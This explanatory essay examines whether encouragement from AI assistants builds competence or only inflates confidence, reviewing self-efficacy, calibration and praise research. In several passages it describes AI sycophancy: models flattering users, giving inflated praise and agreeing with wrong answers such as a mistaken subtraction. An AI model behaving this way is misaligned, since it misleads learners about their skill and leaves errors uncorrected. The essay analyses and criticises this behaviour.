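# When encouragement from an AI raises real competence and when it inflates it

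## What is meant by encouragement, self-efficacy and competence?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini answer questions, explain material and comment on people's work. They also encourage their users by praising drafts, reassuring people who doubt themselves and agreeing with opinions. Psychologists have studied encouragement from parents, teachers and therapists for decades, and researchers have more recently begun to study encouragement from AI. A central question in both fields is whether encouragement makes people more competent or only more confident.

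Suppose a student solves a probability problem and asks an AI assistant for comments on her solution, and the reply begins by calling it excellent. She may then take on harder problems, stay with them longer and learn to solve problems she couldn't solve before. Or her ability may stay the same while she comes to believe that she can solve more, and she may skip the revision she needed. She would probably feel much the same in both cases and, if asked, would probably say that the assistant had helped.

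### Self-efficacy

Self-efficacy is a person's belief that they can carry out a particular task. The psychologist Albert Bandura built a theory around the idea, and in *Self-efficacy* (Bandura, 1977) he separated it from an outcome expectation, the belief that a certain behaviour would lead to a certain result. A student can be certain that two hours of practice a day would get her through the exam and still doubt that she can keep it up. If an assistant praises her study plan, the praise concerns whether the plan would work and may do nothing for her belief that she can follow it.

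Self-efficacy also differs from several things people call "confidence", which James Maddux distinguishes in a later survey chapter also titled *Self-Efficacy*. Self-esteem is what people believe about themselves and how they feel about it. Someone may think well of herself while knowing that she can't integrate by parts, and her efficacy in a subject affects her self-esteem only as far as she cares about the subject. General confidence is broader than self-efficacy. Questionnaires for "general self-efficacy" exist, but Maddux notes that they are less useful than specific ones for predicting what people will do in a specific situation, so a study of statistics homework should ask about statistics.

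Motivation is also distinct from self-efficacy. People can badly want to do something they doubt they can do, and, as Bandura points out, they choose not to do many things they are certain they could do because they have no reason to.

In Bandura's theory, these beliefs influence how hard people try and how long they persist. Hearing from others that one can do something (verbal persuasion) is a weaker source of these beliefs than succeeding through one's own effort (mastery experience). But Bandura said from the start that expecting to succeed does not produce the performance if the person lacks the necessary skills. So accepting the theory still leaves the question of where the student's skills come from.

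### Competence, and what people do with help

Competence is what a person can do without help, so measuring it requires a test without the AI, preferably some time after practice ends. Assisted performance is how well the person does while the AI is helping, and it can be excellent even when competence is poor. For example, if a student hands in a flawless essay after three rounds of an AI's corrections, the essay shows what they can produce together but not how well she writes alone.

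The distinction between performance and learning is much older than chatbots. Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, use "performance" for the temporary changes that a teacher can observe during practice or just after it, and "learning" for the relatively permanent changes that support later recall and use in new settings. Yan, Greiff and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI*, give the example of a student who crams the night before a test, does well, and later can't recall or apply the material. They complain that research on AI in education often treats the two as the same. *The generative paradox* (2026) makes a similar distinction between what people and systems produce together and what people can understand, challenge, repair and reproduce once the assistance changes or disappears.

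Assisted performance still matters. If the assistant will always be available and nobody needs to do the task alone, people may care only about what the person and the assistant produce together. But assisted performance shouldn't be treated as a measure of what the person can do alone.

A drop in someone's score when AI help is removed does not show that the AI has made them worse. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026), a proposal for how to study people who check facts with AI, distinguishes the tool's immediate contribution from the effect of earlier use on skill. If someone scores 16 out of 20 with the tool and 12 immediately afterwards without it, the gap of 4 is what the tool contributes at that moment. They might have scored 12, or 10, before they ever used it. To find out whether earlier use changed their skill, a researcher has to compare their later unaided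 score with that of similar people who spent the practice time differently.

Calibration is how closely a person's confidence matches their actual performance. Overestimation is the amount by which a person's estimate of their score exceeds their actual score. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) gives the example of a student who believes he got five questions right on a ten-item quiz but got only three, so he overestimates his score by two.

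Moore and Healy separate overestimation from two other errors also called overconfidence. Overplacement is wrongly believing that one did better than other people, and overprecision is being too certain that one's belief is accurate. An assistant could encourage any of the three, for example overplacement by saying "Few students see this so quickly" or overprecision by saying "You're definitely right." Moore and Healy also warn that the common method of asking people how sure they are of each answer mixes overestimation with overprecision. Asking them to estimate their total score over a set of questions reduces the problem.

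A predicted score is a convenient but imperfect measure of self-efficacy, because it reflects what people expect they *will* do. Maddux insists that self-efficacy concerns what they believe they *can* do. For example, a student with a bad cold may predict a lower score without losing confidence in her algebra.

### The kinds of encouragement

*The Praise Paradox* (Brummelman, Crocker and Bushman, 2016) defines praise as an explicit positive judgement, in words, of another person's products, actions or traits, by the speaker's own subjective standards, so a mark on a standardised test is not praise. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026), which studies praise from language models (the systems behind AI assistants), uses nearly the same definition but counts "That's correct" as praise of the lowest intensity. It excludes sympathy such as "I understand why you feel that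 way", which accepts a feeling without judging the person or the work. For questions about learning, it seems better to separate praise from statements that an answer is correct, because "That's correct" gives a student information about her answer and "brilliant" may give her none.

Ability praise, which many psychologists call person praise, credits success to a trait. *The Perils and Promises of Praise*, published by the education association ASCD, gives the example "You must be smart at these problems". Effort praise credits success to the work put in, as in "You worked so hard!". It is one kind of process praise, which also includes praise for the method a person chose, such as "What a clever approach!" (Corpus and Good, 2020, *The Effects of Praise on Children's Intrinsic Motivation Revisited*). People often treat effort praise and process praise as the same thing, but the difference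 matters because a student can work very hard at a bad method.

An assistant can also praise something specific in the work, such as by saying "your second paragraph answers the objection before the reader can raise it". Corpus and Good describe a form of this that involves hardly any judgment, such as pointing out to a child that she combined colours to make different shades of brown. A student who receives specific praise learns which feature worked and could repeat it, whereas a student told "excellent draft" has to guess.

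Inflated praise is praise stronger than the work deserves. Any kind of praise described above can be inflated, whether it is for someone's ability or for a paragraph they wrote. Brummelman and colleagues therefore treat the focus of praise and its extremity as separate dimensions. They illustrate extremity with the step from calling a drawing "beautiful" to calling it "incredibly beautiful".

The adverb alone doesn't settle the matter, though, because some drawings are incredibly beautiful. Vennemeyer and colleagues try to measure inflation by subtraction. For each target of praise (the person, the process or the product) they score how much praise a reply contains, P, estimate how much the situation warrants, W, and define the excess as

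excess praise = max(0, P − W).

If a reply's praise scores 0.8 where 0.3 was warranted, the excess is 0.5. If the reply gives less praise than was warranted, the excess is zero, so the measure does not distinguish too little praise from the right amount. In the model, the warranted level of praise, W, rises with the quality of the contribution relative to the ability expected of that user. Warm praise for adding 5 + 5 may suit a small child but be absurd for a professor of mathematics. This is a sensible account of manners, but it adds a second standard, because an essay can be good for a beginner and still be weak. A beginner who hears only "great work" may not know which standard the assistant meant.

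Encouragement can accompany criticism instead of praise, as when a teacher criticises a piece of work and assures the student that they can meet a hard standard. *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust* (Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues, 2014) tested whether such messages could restore minority adolescents' trust in critical feedback. As the Stanford Graduate School of Education described the procedure, teachers marked seventh-graders' essays with the usual criticisms, and the researchers then attached one of two notes at random. One explained the criticisms with the words "I have very high expectations and I know you can reach them". The other said only that the comments were there as feedback. The first note makes a claim about what the student could do next, not about the quality of the essay, which puts it closer to Bandura's verbal persuasion than most compliments are.

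Agreement with the user's view is another separate behaviour. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) uses sums to distinguish sycophantic agreement from genuine agreement. Suppose a user says she believes that 18 − 12 = 5 and asks for the answer. If the model replies 5, the agreement is sycophantic, provided the same model answers 6 when nobody has suggested an answer. Without that check, the model might simply not know the answer. If the user says 6 and the model replies 6, the agreement is genuine. Praise can vary independently of both kinds of agreement, since a model can call the user brilliant while correcting her sum, or confirm the wrong sum without complimenting her.

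Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to put agreeing with or flattering the user ahead of accuracy. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), a theoretical paper, argues that the usual classifications of sycophancy omit alignment with the user's feelings, which probably includes much of what people find encouraging in a chatbot. Agreement is a particular danger for learning because, while praise for ability may give a student too high an opinion of herself, agreement with a wrong answer also leaves her mistake uncorrected.

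### A twenty-question example

An invented example shows how these quantities can diverge. A learner predicts that she will get 14 questions right on a 20-question test, taken without help. She gets 12, so she has overestimated her score by 2. She then spends time with an encouraging assistant and takes a second test of equal difficulty, again without help. The table shows two possible outcomes.

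| | Predicted score | Actual score | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the encouragement | 14 | 12 | 2 |
| Afterwards, if only confidence rises | 17 | 12 | 5 |
| Afterwards, if competence rises | 15 | 15 | 0 |

A researcher who collected only the predictions would see confidence go up both times. It goes up by 3 where the learner gained nothing and by 1 where she gained three correct answers, so anyone who ranked assistants by how confident their users felt would pick the wrong one. A finer questionnaire would not fix this, because a learner who predicts 17 and scores 17 gives the same answer to the confidence question as one who predicts 17 and scores 12.

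The two outcomes can also occur together. If the learner predicts 20 the second time and scores 15, she has become more competent, but her overestimation has grown from 2 to 5. The change in overestimation is the change in the prediction minus the change in the score, here 6 − 3 = 3. Neither the test scores nor the survey alone would show both changes.

### What a study has to measure

A study of this question therefore needs to measure both confidence and unaided skill on the same task. Bandura called for something similar in 1977, with beliefs and performance both assessed at significant points in the process of change. The skill test should use new questions because, as Trattner notes, a good score may otherwise reflect only memory of an answer the learner saw earlier. The study should also specify what "unaided" allows, since a test with a textbook and web search measures a different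 ability from a closed-book one, even if neither permits AI.

Showing that encouragement raised competence requires a comparison group that didn't receive it. Suppose encouraged learners go from 12 to 15 correct answers on average, while similar learners who received the same explanations in neutral language go from 12 to 14. The encouragement then accounts for one extra correct answer, and practice and explanation account for the other two. Both groups must get the same help, because an assistant that praises more may also explain more or correct less. Yeager and colleagues' bland note is a good model, since it kept the teacher's criticisms and changed only the message around them. Learners should also be randomly assigned to the groups, because people who seek out a flattering assistant may differ from other learners.

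Studies need a comparison group to measure changes in confidence as much as changes in skill, because people misjudge their scores even when nobody has praised them. Moore and Healy explain this with a simple model. Someone who has finished a quiz but not seen the mark has only a rough sense of how it went, so their best estimate lies between the score they expected beforehand and the score that rough sense suggests. If a learner expected 14, scored 10 and gives the two equal weight, she will estimate 12 and overestimate by 2. On an easy quiz where she scored 18, she will estimate 16 and underestimate by 2. If the second test in a study happened to be harder than the first, overestimation could therefore grow without any encouragement, and a researcher without a comparison group might well attribute the increase to the assistant.

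Finally, a study needs a second test after a delay, because a test given minutes after a session can measure knowledge that the learner will have lost by the following week. Taking a test is also practice, so both groups should take the same tests. The researcher should ask for a new prediction before the later test, because the boost in confidence from a compliment may fade too. A learner who felt sure of scoring 17 on Monday may have gone back to expecting 14.

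## Does believing you can do a task make you do it better?

Encouragement could make people more competent without teaching them anything, if the confidence it gave them changed what they did next. Bandura proposed in 1977 that belief affects whether people start a task at all, because they avoid situations they think they can't cope with and enter those they think they can. It also affects how hard they try and how long they persist when the task becomes difficult or unpleasant. People who persist get more practice and more chances to succeed, and success strengthens their belief, while those who give up early keep their doubts because they never learn what they might have managed.

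Belief can't replace missing skills, so the theory depends on whether confident people attempt more tasks, try harder and persist longer. Psychologists have disagreed most about effort.

### Where the belief comes from

Bandura traced self-efficacy to four sources: mastery experience, watching other people, verbal persuasion and the state of one's own body.

Mastery experience comes first because it is direct evidence. Successes raise self-efficacy and repeated failures lower it, especially early on. Overcoming a later failure through sustained effort can even make someone more persistent. But the effect of a success also depends on how people interpret it. They learn nothing new about their ability from an easy success, and if they had a lot of outside help, they may credit the help, which complicates the effect of succeeding with an AI.

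Watching someone else succeed is weaker evidence of your own ability than succeeding yourself, because you have to infer that you could do it too. In the research Bandura reviewed, people with phobias benefited more from watching someone struggle and then succeed than from watching an expert succeed easily.

Bodily arousal affects how capable people feel because they read a racing heart as a sign that they aren't coping. Some researchers tried to use this by giving people with phobias false readings suggesting that the feared object no longer upset them. The better-designed studies found little or no change in fearful behaviour. Bandura concluded that false assurances are a poor way to create lasting beliefs about oneself.

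Bandura was almost as sceptical about verbal persuasion, which he thought people use so widely because it is easy and always available. Suppose a student has failed three statistics exams and her tutor tells her that she can pass the fourth. Her record gives her reason to doubt the tutor, and one more bad result could undo any confidence she gained. Bandura expected the effect of persuasion to depend on how credible, expert and trustworthy the speaker seemed, though he noted that nobody had yet tested this for self-efficacy.

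Bandura expected people who are told they can master something, and who also get practical help with it, to try harder than people who get only the help. He expected persuasion to backfire when conditions don't make success likely, because the person tries, fails, stops trusting the persuader and ends up with less self-efficacy than before. In *Self-Efficacy Mechanism in Human Agency*, Bandura (1982) wrote that persuasion can contribute to success if the raised self-appraisal stays "within realistic bounds".

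This prediction assumes that the failure happens. A student who always works with an assistant that tells her she is doing well may see no evidence to the contrary until the exam, so her inflated belief could last much longer than Bandura's account of persuasion suggests.

The evidence for ranking persuasion so low was thin in 1977. Bandura cited experiments in which therapists told people with phobias that a treatment would work, and the effects were weak or inconsistent. But the experimenters hadn't checked whether people believed the message, and the message was about the treatment, not what the patients could do. He admitted both problems and listed persuasion among the sources that still needed testing. By 1982 he could cite a comparison by Biran and Wilson in which mastery produced stronger self-efficacy than persuasion did.

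### The snake-phobia studies

Bandura's own tests used adults whose fear of snakes disrupted their lives. In the main experiment, one group received what he called participant modelling. A therapist helped them, with whatever aids they needed, to do progressively more frightening things with a boa constrictor, until they could let it crawl freely in their laps. They then spent a short time handling it on their own. A second group watched the therapist do the same things for the same length of time, and a third group had no treatment.

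Before and after treatment, everyone privately marked which of 18 increasingly threatening tasks they thought they could do and how certain they were. The researchers then tested them with a different boa and with a corn snake, which looks very different from a boa.

People who had handled the snake ended up with the strongest self-efficacy and completed the most tasks in the test. Those who had watched came next, and the untreated group came last. Self-efficacy after treatment correlated with later behaviour at .83 among those who had handled the snake and .84 among those who had watched. What people said they could do on individual tasks matched what they did 89% of the time in the first group and 86% in the second.

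Bandura found that people's confidence predicted their later performance better than their past success did, which answers the objection that they were just reporting what they had already managed. Everyone who went through participant modelling had completed all the treatment tasks by the end, but not all of them were fully confident. Predicting that everyone in this group would complete every task with the corn snake was wrong 52% of the time. Predicting it for the fully confident people was wrong 24% of the time. The difference was small with the second boa (28% against 21%), so confidence improved the predictions most where the situation was least familiar.

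Another study used desensitisation, in which people relax while imagining frightening scenes until the scenes no longer make them anxious. Everyone reached that point, but their self-efficacy afterwards varied widely and correlated at .74 with how they behaved with a real snake.

These are good predictions, but a belief can predict behaviour without causing it. Bandura's 1982 article describes a more direct test, in which he and his colleagues raised the self-efficacy of people with phobias to a low, medium or high level chosen in advance and then measured what they could do. People raised to a higher level did more, and the same people did more again after a further increase. The researchers produced these increases by taking people through more feared tasks or, in a second experiment, by showing them how the feared object behaves and how to control it. Both procedures give people new information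 as well as more confidence, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of belief.

Phobias are also close to the best possible case for the theory. Bandura pointed out that all the participants in the main experiment already had the physical abilities the tasks required and some incentive to overcome their fear. Almost anyone can pick up a snake if they are willing to, but willingness isn't enough for a student who doesn't know how to integrate by parts. Also, nobody in these experiments gained confidence merely from being told they could do the task, which is what most encouragement from an AI consists of.

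### Do confident people do better because they are confident?

Confidence and performance are also correlated outside the clinic. Stajkovic and Luthans (1998), in *Self-Efficacy and Work-Related Performance*, pooled 114 studies covering 21,616 people and found an average correlation of .38 between self-efficacy and work performance. Squaring that figure gives about .14, so differences in self-efficacy are associated with roughly 14% of the variation in performance.

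The link between self-efficacy and performance shrinks when researchers also account for intelligence, personality and experience. Self-efficacy then adds relatively little predictive power overall. It still helps predict performance on simple jobs or tasks, but not on moderately or highly complex ones. That is discouraging for education, since learning statistics or writing an essay is not simple.

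The most likely reason for the shrinkage is that able people tend to know they are able. In *Response to Bandura*, a reply to Bandura's criticisms of his experiments, Jeffrey Vancouver argues that capacity may produce good performance, which may then produce self-efficacy. Self-efficacy and performance would then correlate even if confidence had no effect on performance. When researchers control for past performance, the link usually becomes negligible. Bandura objects that past performance was itself partly a result of self-efficacy, so controlling for it removes some of the effect researchers are trying to measure. Vancouver accepts that this could be right. He therefore follows the same person through repeated attempts, since a person's capacity changes much less from one attempt to the next than it differs between people.

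Sitzmann and Yeo (2013) pooled studies of this type in *A Meta‐Analytic Investigation of the Within‐Person Self‐Efficacy Domain*. When people felt more confident than usual, they tended to do somewhat better afterwards, with a correlation of .23. But when the researchers controlled for the steady trend over time, the correlation fell to .06 and was no longer statistically significant. Past performance predicted later self-efficacy more strongly, with a correlation of .40, or .30 after the same correction.

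The trend matters because practice can raise both confidence and scores. If a learner scores 10, 12, 14 and 16 on successive tests and feels a little surer before each one, her confidence and her scores will correlate almost perfectly even if confidence contributes nothing. But removing the trend may also hide a real effect of confidence, which could have raised her scores by keeping her practising. The .06 is therefore better evidence that a momentary lift in confidence does little for the next attempt than that confidence does nothing over a year.

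Longitudinal studies of education, which measure both confidence and performance at two points in time, are consistent with confidence having a small effect on performance. In pooled results from 2,688 learners, performance had a standardised effect of .205 on later self-efficacy, while self-efficacy had an effect of .071 on later performance. If exam marks have a standard deviation of 15 points, the smaller effect means that a student who is one standard deviation more confident than another with equal earlier marks would score about one point higher. Among children, performance affected later beliefs, but beliefs had no detectable effect on later performance.

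Richard, Diefendorff and Martin (2006), in *Revisiting the Within-Person Self-Efficacy and Performance Relation*, found the same imbalance in two learning settings, a course with several exams and a computerised laboratory task. Students who did well became more confident, but the researchers did not find that greater confidence improved performance. So there is much stronger support for the part of Bandura's loop where success raises belief than for the part where belief improves performance, which encouragement would depend on.

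### The student who stops revising

Vancouver went further and argued that confidence can make people do worse. He drew on William Powers's version of control theory, which treats behaviour as an attempt to close the gap between where people are and where they want to be. If people become more confident and their goal stays the same, the gap seems smaller and they have less reason to work.

Suppose a student needs 60 marks out of 100 to pass an exam. She would get 40 if she took it today, and each hour of revision adds 4 marks. She knows how much each hour adds and stops revising once a pass seems certain, so how long she revises depends on what she thinks she would score today.

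| Score she thinks she would get today | Gap she sees | Hours she revises | Exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 32 | 8 | 72 |
| 40 (correct) | 20 | 5 | 60 |
| 52 | 8 | 2 | 48 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

As long as she sees a gap and tries to close it,

exam score = target − (believed score − actual score).

Her exam score falls by one mark for each mark by which she overestimates herself. If an assistant's compliments move her from the second row to the third, she will feel better prepared but fail by 12 marks.

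The example leaves out two things that would change the result. If she took a practice paper after two hours, she would discover her mistake and could carry on revising. If she were so pessimistic that a pass seemed impossible, she might not revise at all, and would then score 40, like the student who thinks she has already passed.

An experiment by Vancouver, More and Yoder found both halves of this pattern, with confidence making people more willing to start a task but less willing to spend time on it. As Beck and Schmidt (2018) describe in *Negative Relationships Between Self-Efficacy and Performance Can Be Adaptive*, participants had to click on squares that moved randomly around a screen. Before each round, they learned how big the square would be and chose how many seconds to set aside for it, up to ten. Smaller squares lowered their confidence, and they skipped those rounds more often.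 But when they did decide to try, they set aside more time for smaller squares.

The earlier experiments that began the dispute used Mastermind, a game in which players work out a hidden pattern of colours from feedback on each guess. Vancouver, Thompson and Williams (2001), in *The changing signs in the relationships among self-efficacy, personal goals, and performance*, followed 56 undergraduates through repeated games. As they had predicted, players tended to do worse in games they began with higher self-efficacy. Across players in the Mastermind studies, however, those who were more confident on average also performed better on average, with a correlation of .54.

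In *Two studies examining the negative effect of self-efficacy on performance* (2002), Vancouver, Thompson and colleagues then deliberately raised players' self-efficacy to test whether it was the cause, and performance fell. They suspected that confident players thought less carefully about the feedback they already had, so they also counted players' logical errors in using it.

Yeo and Neal (2006), in *An examination of the dynamic relationship between self-efficacy and performance*, found the same reversal in people practising an air traffic control task. Those with higher average self-efficacy did better than others, but a given person did worse when their own self-efficacy was higher. Vancouver, Gullekson and colleagues (2014), in *Finding a Between-Person Negative Effect of Self-Efficacy on Performance*, also found a negative effect when they compared separate groups in an experiment.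 Higher self-efficacy lowered motivation and the quality of performance, although it increased the number of tasks people took on.

The closest real case to the revising student is in *When self-efficacy negatively relates to motivation and performance in a learning context* (Vancouver and Kendall, 2006). About two days before each exam in a course, students estimated the grade they would get if they took it immediately, and said how long they planned to study. A given student planned less study before the exams they felt better prepared for.

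The effect on exam results was much less certain. It was negative but only just statistically significant (p = .046), and with newer software the p-value rose to .051 while the estimated size of the effect stayed the same. The difference between these p-values matters little. Vancouver says he never expected a clear effect on grades, because it requires students to be badly wrong about how prepared they are and to rely heavily on that belief when deciding how long to study. Students who judge their preparation accurately can study less without harm. He adds that he and Kendall did not try to mislead students about their preparation, as a direct intervention might. Inflated praise could be such an intervention, so the small effect in this course may understate the effect of a flattering assistant.

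### Bandura's reply, and when doing less is sensible

Bandura and the psychologist Edwin Locke answered the early experiments in *Negative self-efficacy and goal effects revisited* (2003). They argued that people close gaps between their performance and their goals, but also create new ones by setting themselves harder goals, which they then work towards. They supported this with nine meta-analyses and research on goal-setting, which in their view showed that self-efficacy and personal goals raise both motivation and performance.

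Suppose the compliments that convince the revising student she would score 52 also make her more ambitious, so that she aims for 76 instead of a bare pass. She sees a gap of 24 marks, revises for six hours and scores 64, which is better than she would have done with an accurate belief and a target of 60. Confidence helps her only if it raises her goal by more than it inflates her estimate of her own score. The second study by Vancouver, Thompson and Williams, with 185 undergraduates, is consistent with this: self-efficacy predicted better performance among those assigned a difficult goal.

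The nine meta-analyses are less persuasive. To the extent that they compare confident people with unconfident ones, ability may again be producing both the confidence and the results.

Bandura and Locke also objected to the Mastermind experiments, mainly because they thought success at the game was luck. Vancouver replied that some players were consistently better than others, which couldn't happen in a game of pure chance, and that he had excluded games won on the first guess. Another complaint was that short experiments give people too little mastery experience to form proper beliefs. *Exploring the possible negative effects of self-efficacy upon performance*, a Bangor University thesis, reports a test of this in which each participant took 800 golf putts over four sessions. Self-efficacy had a weak positive effect on putting in only one of the sessions, so longer practice didn't restore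 the strong benefit that Bandura's theory predicts.

In a later article, Bandura called the supposed negative effects "self-debilitating" and attributed them to faulty methods. Beck and Schmidt think this overlooks how confidence helps people divide their limited time. A student who is sure of her algebra would be foolish to keep revising it while her geometry is weak. Putting less effort into algebra may improve her results overall.

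In one study, 70 undergraduates answered 42 school-level maths problems in six blocks of seven. Some had seven minutes for each block and the rest had as long as they liked. Before each block, all the students rated their confidence from 0 to 100%. Among students with unlimited time, a rise of ten percentage points in a student's confidence was associated with spending about 12 more seconds on each problem. Among those with a time limit, the same rise was associated with spending about 5 seconds less.

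Spending less time per problem helped the time-limited students up to a point. Beck and Schmidt estimate that going from low to moderate confidence cut the time per problem from 56 seconds to 43 and raised the share of correct answers from 59% to 64%, because students left more time for later problems. Going from moderate to high confidence cut the time further, to 29 seconds, but the share of correct answers fell back to 59%. These estimates cover only the effect that confidence has by changing how long students spend. Students who were more confident on average scored higher, as one would expect if able students know they are able. But changes in a student's confidence from block to block did not reliably predict their scores, and the time limit made no significant difference to that.

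In a second experiment, Beck and Schmidt used false feedback to change people's confidence. The 74 working adults in the analysis, recruited online, had 25 minutes to divide between choosing stocks and solving maths problems. After a practice round on the stocks, the researchers told half of them that they had scored 46 points out of 50 and the other half that they had scored 22, whatever their real scores. Those given the high score became more confident about the stock task but not about the maths. They also set aside less time for the stocks, an average of 10.2 minutes compared with 11.6 for the other group.

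Because the feedback was randomly assigned, this is among the clearest evidence that simply telling people they have done well makes them plan less work on that task. It is much weaker evidence about results. The two groups' total scores hardly differed, and the benefit Beck and Schmidt report comes from a statistical analysis of how people used their time, in which confidence improved the total only for people who would otherwise have spent too long on the stocks. Beck and Schmidt warn against creating "vastly inaccurate" self-efficacy, since people who badly misjudge their ability can't divide their time well.

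### When more belief should help and when it should hurt

Bandura anticipated part of this dispute in 1982. He suggested that some self-doubt spurs people to learn but gets in their way when they have to use what they've learned. He cited Gavriel Salomon's study of children learning from different media. With media the children considered difficult, those with higher self-efficacy put in more mental effort and learned more, but with media they considered easy, the more confident children put in less effort and learned poorly.

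More belief should therefore help most when the skill is within reach and doubt stops the person from using it. This was true of the people with snake phobias, and it is true of a student who knows the material but freezes in an exam or leaves blank a question she could have answered. More belief should also help a student who could pass with a week's work but thinks passing is impossible, because even a modest rise in belief may get her to start. In each case an attempt has a fair chance of success, and that success can then support the belief after the encouragement stops.

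Inflated confidence is likely to hurt performance when someone still has a lot to learn and decides how much to prepare by judging how far they have to go. The danger is greater if their goal is fixed, as it is for someone who only wants to pass, and if nothing will reveal the mistake before it counts. Heavy flattery is therefore less dangerous for a student who sits a practice paper every few days than for one whose only feedback is an assistant's opinion of her work.

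So the same student may need different encouragement at different times. Three weeks before the exam, hearing that she is ready could lead her to revise several hours less. On the morning of the exam, when it is too late to revise, the same words might stop her from giving up on a hard question.

What the encouragement is about matters too. Bandura thought people do best when they strongly believe they can withstand failure but are somewhat uncertain about the challenge ahead. Telling the student who would score 40 today "You can pass this if you put in about five hours" supports her belief that she can do the work without hiding that she is 20 marks short. "You're nearly there" may please her more, but if it convinces her that she would already score 52, she will stop three hours too soon.

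## Does it matter whether praise is for ability or for effort?

Praise often comes with an explanation of the success. If a teacher tells a girl that she solved some puzzles because she is smart, and she then can't solve the next ones, she may conclude that she isn't smart. If the teacher had credited her hard work, the girl could conclude that she needs to work harder. *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance* (Mueller and Dweck, 1998) reports six studies that tested this idea with American fifth graders, aged 9 to 12.

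Most parents at the time seem to have favoured ability praise. In an earlier poll by Mueller and Dweck, 85% of parents thought they had to praise children's ability after a good performance to make them feel smart. Some research supported this view. Dale Schunk had found that ability praise sometimes raised children's self-efficacy more than effort praise did. Another team had found that children improved more at mathematics after being told they had "excellent ability" than after being told they had worked hard. But these studies had mainly involved children who were succeeding, and Mueller and Dweck wanted to know what happened when praised children later failed.

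### One sentence of praise, then a failure

In the largest of the six studies, 128 children each worked alone with an experimenter on three sets of ten Raven's matrices, puzzles that involve finding the piece that completes a pattern. They had four minutes for each set. After the first set, which was moderately difficult, the experimenter told every child "That's a really high score" and claimed that they had solved at least 80% of the problems they answered. In fact, they had solved about two-thirds on average. She also told 41 of the children "You must be smart at these problems" and another 41 "You must have worked hard at these problems". The other 46 heard nothing more.

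The children then chose what kind of problem they would like to work on if there was time at the end. Three options offered a good chance of doing well or looking smart. The fourth was "problems that I'll learn a lot from, even if I won't look so smart". Of the children praised for ability, 67% chose one of the first three options, compared with 8% of those praised for effort. The children told only about their score split about evenly between the first three options and the fourth.

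The children then tried a set of puzzles suitable for children two years older. They solved an average of 1.6 out of 10, and the experimenter told them all that they had done "a lot worse". To explain their failure, they divided a paper wheel of 36 segments between lack of ability, lack of effort and lack of time. Those praised for intelligence gave about 16 segments to lack of ability and 5 to lack of effort, while those praised for effort gave about 10 and 12. In their ratings of the problems, the children praised for intelligence also reported less enjoyment and less desire to take them home than those praised for effort.

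Finally, everyone did a third set, as difficult as the first. The table shows how the average number of problems solved changed from the first set to the third in the three studies that used the same kind of puzzle throughout.

| | Ability praise | Effort praise | Score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (128 children) | −0.92 | +1.21 | +0.13 |
| Study 3 (88 children) | −0.37 | +1.23 | +0.34 |
| Study 5 (46 children) | −0.50 | +1.00 | +0.38 |

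In another study, 48 children were praised for their performance on Raven's matrices but then failed at a different kind of puzzle, fitting the pieces of a shape together mentally. On a final, easier set of these new puzzles, the group praised for ability solved 4.4 problems and the group praised for effort solved 6.8, so the effect seemed to carry over to a different task.

After the failure in Mueller and Dweck's Study 3, the 88 children could read either a folder of strategies for solving the puzzles or a folder showing other children's average scores. Of the children praised for intelligence, 86% chose the scores, compared with 23% of those praised for effort. When the children wrote anonymously to a child in another state about how they had done, 38% of those praised for intelligence overstated their score, compared with 13% of those praised for effort.

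### How the praise is supposed to work

According to Mueller and Dweck, children who hear that a high score means they are smart learn to treat any score as a measure of their intelligence. They therefore prefer tasks that will produce good scores, and blame their ability for bad ones. The praise may also suggest that intelligence is fixed. On a scale from 1 to 6, children praised for intelligence rated the statement that people can't do much to change their intelligence at 4.2 on average, while children praised for effort rated it at 2.2. Corpus and Good add that a sentence such as "You are good at math" generalises about the child, so a later failure seems to contradict it, whereas the same failure wouldn't contradict a remark about one afternoon's work.

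Mueller and Dweck also tested a simpler explanation, that ability praise raised the children's hopes and so made the failure more disappointing. Straight after the praise, they asked 51 children how well they expected to do on another set of problems. On a six-point scale, the average answer was 5.5 after ability praise and 5.1 after either effort praise or hearing only the score. The differences were not statistically significant, though with 17 children in each group, the test could easily have missed a modest difference. But on this evidence, ability praise did not make children much more confident than effort praise did. If it did harm, it probably did so by changing what failure meant to them.

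The children praised for being smart might also have been upset because they had disappointed the experimenter who praised them. So in Study 5, a second experimenter who did not know which praise each child had received told the children they had done poorly, and the difference between the praise groups remained.

The effects in these studies are very large. Across the four studies that tested performance after failure, the gap between ability praise and effort praise was about 0.7 to 1.3 standard deviations. A gap of 1.3 is equivalent to about 20 IQ points, and one sentence of praise supposedly produced it. Dweck has since argued, with David Yeager, that about 0.2 standard deviations is the most an educational programme can be expected to achieve on real-world results such as grades. Laboratory effects measured within minutes are usually larger than effects on grades, but the comparison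 is still a good reason to want an independent replication.

### The replication in Harbin

Yue Li and Timothy Bates of the University of Edinburgh did so with 624 children at primary schools in Harbin, in north-eastern China. They described the work in a preprint, *Does mindset affect children's ability, school achievement, or response to challenge?*, and then in a journal article, *You can't change your basic ability, but you work at things* (2019). Some results differ between the two.

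Their first study, with 190 children, followed the original closely, using the same type of puzzle, translations of the same two sentences of praise, and the same news of failure after a hard set. They left out the group that heard only its score so that they could put more children into the comparison between praise for effort and praise for ability. On the final set, the children praised for effort did better by about 0.24 standard deviations. The p-value was .064 in the preprint and .049 in the article, which are about equally weak evidence even though only the second is below the usual threshold of .05. The type of praise had no significant effect on any of the eight measures of motivation and of how children explained their results. The average p-value for these was .48, about what one would expect if the type of praise made no difference.

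For the second and third studies, with 222 and 212 children, Li and Bates added an active control, meaning a group that receives a different message instead of no message. Effort praise might both encourage hard work and suggest that ability can grow, and they wanted to separate these two effects. So they told the children in this group that nobody can change their basic ability, but that they worked hard at hard problems and "that's how we get hard things done". This message should have harmed the children if the harm comes from believing that ability is fixed, and helped them if the benefit comes from talk of effort. Li and Bates also added a set of harder puzzles after the failure, because they expected any effect on how children cope with difficulty to be clearest there.

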